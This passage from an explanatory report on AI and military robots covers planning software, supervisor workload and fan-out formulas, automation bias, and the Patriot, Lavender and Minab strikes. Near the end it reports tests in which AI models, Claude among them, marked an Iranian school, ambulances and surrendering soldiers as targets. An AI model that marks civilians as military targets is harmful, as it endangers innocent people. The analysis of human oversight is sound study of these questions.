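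The twelve-minute crossing also includes some very short fights. When the robot comes round a corner and meets a soldier ten metres away, the soldier can fire in under a second, and a remote operator will often lose that duel. A human infantryman in the robot's place would have to shoot quickly or die. Nobody is aboard the robot, so its operator can take an extra second or two to see whether the soldier is surrendering. Waiting means losing more robots, which a commander who is short of them may not accept, but the pressure to shoot first is weaker than it would be for a person.

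### Software that speeds up planning

An army spends much longer planning an attack than firing, so faster planning can save more time. The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, and its image-recognition software marks possible targets for staff to check. *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

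A targeting officer in the same Corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds a target instead of two minutes. Bloomberg also reported that the Corps's soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The recognition software may well have improved since.

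All of these numbers come from the Army, which was the system's customer and had championed it. The comparison with 2003 is also between exercises and a real invasion, and it measures staff numbers and throughput but not how many of the targets were correct. A person who checks a target every 45 seconds may not be checking very carefully.

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared these with military staff working without them. It claimed that in the first trial the tools were seven times as fast as the staff and made no more mistakes.

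In the second trial, people and software chose which aircraft and weapons should strike a given target. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). This makes the software about 400 times faster per plan. But Claude added that not all of its plans would work, because it made subtle mistakes such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

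Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rates the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. Both descriptions can be true if the human plans had flaws too. Seventy per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would reportedly have raised this above 90 per cent. The teams had only two weeks to write their software.

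Most of the software's 400-fold speed advantage disappears once somebody has to read the plans. If an officer needs one minute to check each plan, the software's ten plans take ten minutes and eight seconds, against 16 minutes for the staff to write three. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At a minute per solution, checking the solutions to just one problem would take five hours. Subtle errors take more time and expertise to find than absurd ones. A commander could have another program filter the plans, but he would then have to trust that program.

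Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people in the third trial took about 19 minutes to produce their options, 48 per cent of which were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable. This is evidence that faster decisions are not always less accurate.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The Air Force deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the staff under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, and people, unlike the software, forgot parts of them. The company behind the best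 tool also reformatted all the data so that its program could read it, and data from an enemy is unlikely to be in such good order.

The headline comparison also compares the best tool with typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best staff, or a typical tool with typical staff. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand. The Air Force counts writing these options as one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force organised the trials and announced the results itself, and one of its research units, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected the data on operators in the second trial.

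DASH is decent evidence that software can draft options much faster than people, and sometimes better ones, but it is weak evidence about ground combat because most participants were trained for air operations and no unit had to carry out any of the plans.

### Will tempo push people out?

Thomas K. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that new military systems would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes him as saying that the technology was taking armies somewhere "we may not want to go" but probably couldn't avoid.

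The argument for removing people from the loop is that deciding faster gives an army an advantage in battle, and machines can make more and more of the relevant decisions faster than people. If so, an army that insists on human approval will lose to one that doesn't, and even an army that would prefer to keep people in the loop has to remove them. Sparrow makes a similar point about minotaur teams in a podcast with Henschke, where he worries about an arms race to hand more decisions to AI.

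More recently, Annett and Giordano (2026) argued in *Synthesized Command & Control* that the usual demand for human approval of each lethal strike is "as obvious as it is wrong", because by the time the machine presents a strike for approval it is "far too late". As their subtitle suggests, they still want human choices to guide the machines. That could mean people put more effort into setting limits and priorities beforehand.

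A report by CNAS (2017) found that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army had made the same prediction. They expected a battlefield "singularity", at which human cognition can no longer keep up with the speed of combat. Western writers sometimes cite this as a sign that China will remove people from the loop and that the United States will have to follow.

The PLA's official newspaper mostly publishes the opposite view. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reported that the newspaper published an article on New Year's Eve 2024 saying AI should enhance human decision-makers, not replace them. An analyst writing for War on the Rocks searched the newspaper's archive and found that articles asserting the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI in general rose somewhat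 more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. A party newspaper is not a reliable guide to what an army would do in a losing battle. Even so, people who argue that the United States must automate because China will do so need better evidence than a few theorists of the singularity.

The tempo argument holds for Trophy, and it could also hold for anti-drone guns if drones get faster or appear at shorter range. It is weaker for ground combat in general, because deciding is only one part of an operation, and speeding up one part can't save more time than that part took. The Ukrainian supply robot that made 18 trips in a month spent about five hours on each. If an attack had to wait for such a trip, cutting planning time from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process by about 6 per cent. The gain is much larger when the guns are already in range and have ammunition, since planning may then be most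 of the delay.

Fast decisions also need fast communications. The Philadelphia think tank FPRI (2025) points out that AI-driven command depends on secure, uninterrupted data, which an enemy can cut off by jamming or corrupt by hacking. A headquarters that writes a new plan every minute gains nothing if its units receive one an hour. It may also do harm by changing their orders before they have carried out the last ones.

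Sometimes the delay comes from the chain of command rather than from human thinking. An artillery crew that fires and drives away may be gone within a few minutes. A drone operator who finds the gun and approves the strike in five seconds can catch the crew in time, but a request that passes through three headquarters will take too long. The army could fix this by letting a more junior person approve the strike, which reduces oversight somewhat but keeps a human in the loop. Automation can also shorten the chain of command, but it is often not the simplest way to do so.

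Accuracy matters as much as speed. A wrong decision made in eight seconds can waste ammunition that took days to bring forward, or kill the wrong people, and two automated forces could escalate a fight before either commander understood what was happening. The third DASH trial weakens this objection to automation, because the best tool was both faster and more accurate. If that result holds up with messy data and an enemy trying to deceive the software, there will be little reason to have people draft plans. People could still choose among the plans, since a ground force can usually spare the minutes that takes.

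The number of simultaneous decisions is a harder problem for human control than speed. According to Quillette's article, human approval works only if one person never faces too many decisions in the same second. A five-second approval is negligible for one robot on a twelve-minute crossing. If 30 robots find targets at the same moment and one operator has to approve them one at a time, the last robot waits two and a half minutes.

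## How many machines can one soldier supervise?

One soldier can supervise anywhere from one robot to about a hundred. The number depends mostly on how long each robot can work without help and how long it takes to help it. A robot under remote control in a firefight needs at least one person's full attention. In an American trial, commanders each directed a swarm of a hundred small drones and ground vehicles, but they did not have to judge whether a real person was an enemy.

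### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again, including time spent thinking.

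Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time it takes to help it gives the number of other robots a person can help in the meantime, and adding 1 counts the first robot. Suppose each robot in a supply column drives for 60 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 15 seconds to help it. The operator can help four others in those 60 seconds, so the fan-out is five. Under fire, a robot might need a decision after 10 seconds, and each decision might take 20 seconds. The formula then gives 1.5, which in practice means one robot.

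This assumes that every robot gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that robots often have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

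| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply column | 60 s | 15 s | None | 5 |
| Supply column with waiting | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| Under fire | 10 s | 20 s | None | 1.5, so 1 |

Even these numbers are upper limits. With five robots and no waiting, the operator spends 15 seconds on each robot in every 75-second cycle and never gets a break. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent of five is 3.5, so a careful army would give this operator three robots even if none ever had to wait.

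### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages. It also assumes that the robots are identical and independent, as *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains. Robots in an attack are not independent, because one ambush can stop all of them at once. If all five supply robots needed help at the same moment, the last would wait a minute for the operator's attention.

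Fan-out also depends on how poor a performance the army will accept. A robot's performance usually declines gradually when nobody attends to it, so a lower standard means a longer neglect time and more robots per person. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing the robot down also raises neglect time, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but this would be a bad choice on a road that enemy drones are watching.

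More robots also make each intervention slower, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Difficult terrain shortens neglect time, so a fan-out measured on an open field will be too high for a ruined town.

The formula's biggest omission for armed robots is the harm a mistake can do. A neglected supply robot may sit in a ditch for a minute, but a neglected armed robot may shoot the wrong person if its software lets it fire without approval. The formula can account for this only through the performance threshold, and nobody has a good way to set that threshold for killing.

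### From two robots to a dozen

To measure neglect time, Crandall and colleagues had forty students steer simulated robots through mazes and, between turns, do arithmetic or guide a second robot. After 30 seconds without attention, robots that followed a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 per cent of capacity. Robots that needed a joystick, or a new instruction at each junction, had almost stopped making progress.

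The researchers then predicted how well one person would manage three robots, and tested the predictions on 24 other people. The predictions were mostly close. In complicated mazes with the simpler robots, though, people finished faster than predicted, because they spread the robots out, waited for a target to appear near one of them, and ignored any robot with nothing nearby. This is a sensible way to cope with overload in a maze, but in combat it would leave some robots unsupervised, even if a soldier were formally assigned to them.

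Most estimates for robots that need individual attention fall between about two and twelve. *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 1.66 for a search-and-rescue robot and 2.30 for one that could plan for itself. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* studied a simulated search task, and its results levelled off at about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the number at eight to twelve.

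Newer drones don't clearly exceed this range. *FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose fleet sizes for a study of inspection drones. In pilot tests, each drone needed a person about every 263 seconds, to launch it after charging, change its route, or take manual control after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal. Manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 for the pilot to work out what was happening. If every intervention took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

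### A hundred robots and one commander

The best evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a programme on urban swarms run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its question with "Yes!". It studied two commanders who worked separate shifts during the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

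The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the training town. The commander gave orders such as "surveil this building" rather than steering robots, and software picked suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes and could replace each other when batteries ran low. The formula's limit of a dozen or so doesn't apply here because one order can occupy twenty robots, so the commander's work depends more on the number of orders than on the number of robots. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, similarly found that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if people control it as a group.

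An algorithm used data from body-worn sensors to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. It classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Julie Adams, the lead researcher, told Oregon State University (2024) that the commanders crossed the overload threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions. However, a few minutes is a long time in a firefight, and the percentage doesn't show whether the overload came at critical moments.

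Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week, so ordinary soldiers would probably do worse at first. The workload estimates are somewhat uncertain because the team had trained the algorithm on a different task, a simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft, and took the visual workload from a model instead of measuring it. "One person" counts only the commander. The team wrote mission plans beforehand, other people changed the batteries, and somebody had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" drones that the simulated enemy had knocked out.

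For armed robots, the most important limitation is that nobody had to identify real targets. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemy fighters and bombs, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table. The trial therefore shows that one person can send a hundred robots around a town, but not that one person can judge whom they should attack. If a soldier took five seconds to approve each attack, a fan-out of 100 would be possible only if each robot went more than eight minutes between requests and no two requests overlapped.

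Swarms also change size during a battle. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. When the swarm shrank by two drones, people generally found the next clip at least as hard as when the swarm had been that size all along. When it grew by eight or more, they made more mistakes.

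If this carries over to the battlefield, a soldier who suddenly takes charge of a wounded comrade's robots will supervise all of them worse for a while, and losing a couple of robots won't immediately make supervision easier. But the volunteers were members of the public watching short clips online. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time giving orders and solving new problems.

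### Crews in the field

Armies that use armed ground robots today often need more than one person per robot. When the US Army tested its Robotic Combat Vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, two soldiers in the back of a modified Bradley armoured vehicle operated each robot. One soldier drove it, and the other handled its weapon and sensors.

Ukraine's fighting robots are similar, since a robot under remote control has a neglect time of almost zero. The robot at the crossroads relied on a drone crew as well as its operator. An attack by 28 robots near Lyman would have needed at least 28 operators, unless the robots advanced in turns. An army short of people would like each operator to handle more robots.

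Supply runs are probably where one soldier could most easily supervise many machines. If each robot could drive itself for ten minutes and then needed one minute of help, one operator could handle up to eleven, and none of them would need to recognise an enemy.

### Why more autonomy doesn't simply lower the load

Better software often lets each soldier supervise more robots, but the increase is smaller than one would expect. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to people, who then have a harder job and less practice at it.

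Suppose a robot needs help ten times an hour. Eight of the problems are easy and take 10 seconds each, and two are hard and take 60 seconds each, for a total of 200 seconds. If new software solves all the easy ones, the number of interventions falls by 80 per cent, but the operator's work falls by only 40 per cent, to 120 seconds. If the operator has also stopped following what the robot is doing, and now needs 100 seconds to understand and solve each hard problem, the total is back to 200 seconds.

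Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a robot able to reason from a formal description of its surroundings might work alone for a long time, but that writing the description could take so long that its operator ended up with less free time than before.

Attention is another problem. Bainbridge noted that even motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, volunteers chose routes for a car with different amounts of computer help, until the help stopped working. Those who had relied on full automation then took longer to decide than those who had worked without help, and they had understood the situation less well.

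Researchers call this the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem, which *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust. The name can be confusing because it describes a person's attention, not their authority. A soldier with a working stop button is "on the loop" in the military sense but may not be paying attention.

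Cummings and Mitchell found this loss of awareness in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones. Waiting time from problems the operator hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds from problems in a queue. Including waiting time lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how the software helped.

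The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds, so the human was on the loop. Waiting still reduced capacity by 36 per cent, even though this version should have left people plenty of time to watch. Another version warned people about busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the experiment can't reliably rank the versions. It does suggest that software meant to help people supervise machines can distract them from those machines.

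Workload also tends to peak when supervision matters most. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine sailor who has to review cyber-security alerts while running the combat system. The sailor is busiest in shallow, crowded waters, where a cyber attack would also do the most harm. They propose that software hold back minor alerts when data such as the boat's depth and the number of nearby vessels suggest that the crew are busy. They admit that this could encourage the sailor to accept whatever the software decides, and they haven't yet tested whether such data predict how well people review alerts.

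The same is true of the supply column. Its operator can handle five robots on a quiet road but only one under fire, and conditions may change in a few seconds. The army then has to find supervisors for the other four, stop them, or let them act alone. If it wants people to supervise every robot throughout the fight, it must have enough operators for the worst minute, which removes much of the staff saving expected from the higher fan-out.

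### Putting AI operators in between

*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes splitting the job to relieve the soldier. It criticises designs in which one soldier supervises three weapons that all run the same AI model. If the enemy learns to fool the model, all three weapons fail together, and the soldier usually can't fix them.

One proposed solution is to add "AI operators", specialists who would watch the models while the soldier supervises the weapons. The proposal compares them to mahouts, who drove war elephants while other men fought from the animals' backs. Displays would show the activity inside each neural network. If a model seemed to be performing poorly, the operator could switch the weapon to a model with a different design or training data, or turn the AI off.

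AI assistants on the battlefield would learn by shadowing the human operators and would take over if jamming cut the link. As a last safeguard, conventional software with fixed rules could withdraw the weapons if the AI behaved strangely or went too long without human supervision.

Using several models is a good idea, because one trick is then less likely to defeat every weapon. The soldier would also no longer have to diagnose faulty software during a fight. But the AI operators also count when calculating the number of robots per person. If three soldiers supervise five robots each and share one AI operator, the unit has 3.75 robots per person, not five. Feldman and colleagues don't say how many weapons one operator could look after, and their case rests mainly on historical analogies, not a trial.

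It is also unclear whether people could do the new job well. The AI operator would spend long periods watching for rare faults, and attention fades during such tasks. Feldman and colleagues describe a healthy model as one that behaves neither too simply nor chaotically, but an operator would struggle to judge this in a few seconds. A model can also look healthy while mistaking a surrendering man for an attacker. Somebody still has to look at the man to catch that error, which is the hardest part of the soldier's job.

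Once the link fails, nobody is watching the individual attacks. Feldman and colleagues say the AI assistants would preserve the "ethos" of a human in the loop because they would copy patterns learned from people. But a unit that keeps attacking this way is fully autonomous until contact returns.

The rule that withdraws weapons after a set time is probably the most useful part of the proposal, since it doesn't depend on a tired person noticing a fault. An army could test it fairly easily, and it limits how long the weapons fight without supervision. But an enemy could make the weapons withdraw just by jamming them for long enough, so commanders would be tempted to keep extending the limit.

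## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

Supervisors catch some of a machine's mistakes but miss many, especially when they have nothing to check the machine against. In two experiments with simulated missile strikes, people usually dropped their own judgement when a robot gave a different answer, even though its answers were random. West Point cadets who could look at the evidence themselves followed wrong advice less than one time in ten.

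This problem arises when software picks the target and a person has to check the choice. The operators of Ukraine's remotely controlled robots mostly avoid it because they pick the targets themselves.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

A supervisor in the loop fails by approving a bad attack, which psychologists call an error of commission. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

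A supervisor on the loop fails by not stopping the machine's mistake. This error of omission often happens because the machine raised no alarm. The supervisor has to notice the mistake unprompted, on a screen where things are usually fine, and attention fades in that kind of job.

Supervisors can also be too suspicious. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. Researchers call this excessive suspicion algorithm aversion, and because of it, telling supervisors to distrust the machine is not a solution.

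### A robot that answered at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight images one after another for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and each person had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the person answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions warned that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, and in fact it agreed or disagreed at random.

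The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, who interacted with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. When the robot disagreed with their identification, they changed it 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online. They changed their identification 67 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. People were usually right the first time, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually wrong. The robot's appearance hardly mattered, since even a machine that only displayed text changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time.

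These numbers are alarming, but the participants had only their memory of a briefly shown picture to rely on, and they rated their own confidence at about 55 out of 100. Taking a second opinion was sensible. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was better at the task than they were, although nobody had told them how often it was right. The study did not model real military procedure or set out to test soldiers. It is good evidence about reviewers who can't check the machine's claim, but weaker evidence about an operator watching live video.

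### Nine countries and one military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. Then an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, made a recommendation, and the person could change their answer.

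People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of changing an answer was about 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a little background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust it more than knowing very little or a lot does.

However, these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. The average person got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and so had little to lose by listening to an adviser.

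In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed the AI's wrong answers in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The researchers describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

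The true rates are probably somewhat higher for both groups. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, leaving nothing to give in to. The same problem affects the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Many of these "rejections" must be cases in which the person's first answer was already correct.

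It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from military training, because the cadets were already better at the task in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the earlier participants, and took the test three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were not under fire during the test. The test also covered only approval, so participants never had to notice an error unprompted. There is therefore much less evidence about how well people perform the on-the-loop task, which armies will rely on if they let robots fire first.

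Other research suggests that people do better in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

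In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions, military participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. This is reassuring about moral advice but weak evidence about automation bias, because people with the bias don't usually notice it in themselves.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame both human and machine failures. The automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification systems failed, and the units habitually left the automatic settings on.

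The Tornado crew died because people approved a mistaken attack. The Patriot's software had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed the classification and fired. The F/A-18 case was closer to a failure to stop a mistaken attack. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer only ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired at what the computer had misidentified as a ballistic missile.

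The Patriot crews were trained soldiers who thought a missile was coming at them. They had little time, and their screens mostly showed the software's interpretation of the radar. Watching the same screens more closely might not have saved either aircraft, but a working identification signal probably would have saved the Tornado.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that the army knew roughly 10 per cent of the markings were wrong, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

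The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said it did not use AI to identify militants, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who cite a later *Washington Post* investigation, also think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They think the important factor was how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

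If the officers are right, the check was both too short and too narrow. Confirming that the target is a man catches the error of marking a woman, but it would not catch a male teacher whom the software has mistaken for a fighter, even if it took two minutes. If the *Washington Post* version is right, the most important human decision came earlier, when somebody decided how sure the army had to be.

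### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each finishes in 5.6 hours. If he catches 30 per cent of the errors and rejects none of the correct targets, the army attacks 70 wrong targets. The review lowers the share of wrong attacks from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

The catch rates in this table are invented, but the hours are simple arithmetic.

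| Type of review | Total time | Errors caught | Wrong attacks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each | 5.6 hours | 30 | 70 |
| 10 minutes each, with new evidence | 167 hours | 80 | 20 |
| 10 minutes each, with the data the machine used | 167 hours | 30 | 70 |

The thorough review with new evidence takes 161 more hours than the quick one and prevents 50 more wrong attacks, or about three extra hours per attack prevented. By most moral standards, that is little work to prevent a wrong attack. Twenty-one people could do the extra work in one eight-hour shift, so an army that says it has no time for proper checks may have too few checkers. The last row shows how those hours can be wasted.

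Better software makes the reviewer less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose the software improves until only ten of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. The reviewer now almost never sees an error, and he catches one of the ten. Nine wrong attacks are still far better than 70, but the reviewer contributes almost nothing. If snow or an enemy trick suddenly makes the software much worse, he will be out of the habit of refusing.

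### The school in Minab

The best-documented targeting error of 2026 involved a building far from any ground combat. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the main American target database still listed it as a military facility.

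An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the target database (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). The database's old entry was fed into the Maven system, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays this from a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials. Some of them said that staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

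This looks like the omission form of automation bias, in which people take the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well. But CNN's sources said that the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). If so, the software gave the right warning and people overrode it. The two accounts could both be true if junior staff trusted the system too much and senior commanders were in too much of a hurry.

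*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a third version, in which former officials blame the analysts who had built the target list over many years. The Pentagon's own report would help to settle this, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

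*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is about one every 86 seconds, but the rate doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because planners can choose fixed targets long before a war.

In the case of the school, targeting officials would probably have reached the same answer if they had spent longer on the same database entry. They reportedly used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show a school. This is odd, because commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and play markings. Perhaps the officials had a picture of the school and failed to recognise it.

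Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search would have revealed the school. Later tests make this less convincing. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave current models satellite photos of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69 per cent of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. In other simulations, models picked out ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets (NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*).

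Vals asked the models to find targets, which pushes them to name something. A model asked what a building is used for might do much better. The tests don't show that any of these models contributed to the real strike. Anthropic responded that such uses break its rules and that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Still, an army shouldn't assume that a second AI will catch the first one's mistakes.

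### Who takes the blame?

In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the Minab target (Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026)). They would learn very little from a "yes" unless they also learned what that person had looked at and for how long.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often works as advertising, making a system sound safe without specifying what the person can see or change. They compare it to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates the environmental benefits of its products. They also quote Ben Green, a researcher who has studied governments' use of algorithms. He thinks requiring human oversight lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then "shirk accountability" for the harm.

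Some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can avoid them by adding a person to the process. An army has a similar temptation to add a person if politicians will accept a weapon with a human in the loop but reject the same weapon without one.

Humanwashing reassures people before anything has gone wrong. After a failure, the nearest human operator can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its designers. Unfairly holding the operator responsible is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible.

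Minab doesn't fit Elish's pattern very well so far. The press accounts blame old data, haste, commanders and over-reliance on software, and don't single out a low-ranking reviewer. Palantir's statement shifts responsibility to whoever supplied the data. Blaming human error is convenient for the manufacturer, but it may also be correct.

An army could test its reviewers fairly easily by adding known errors, such as a school or a friendly position, to the queue of proposed targets and counting how many the reviewers reject. It would have to make sure that no weapon could fire at these dummy targets. If the reviewers caught only 5 per cent, for example, the army should stop presenting them as a safeguard.

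### What improves checking?

The West Point comparison gives some support for training, but it can't separate the effect of training from the cadets' other advantages. A short course might even do harm, since in the nine-country survey people with a little background in AI relied on AI most. But the survey measured general knowledge of AI, not the effect of a course, so its result is only a reason to measure that effect before relying on training.

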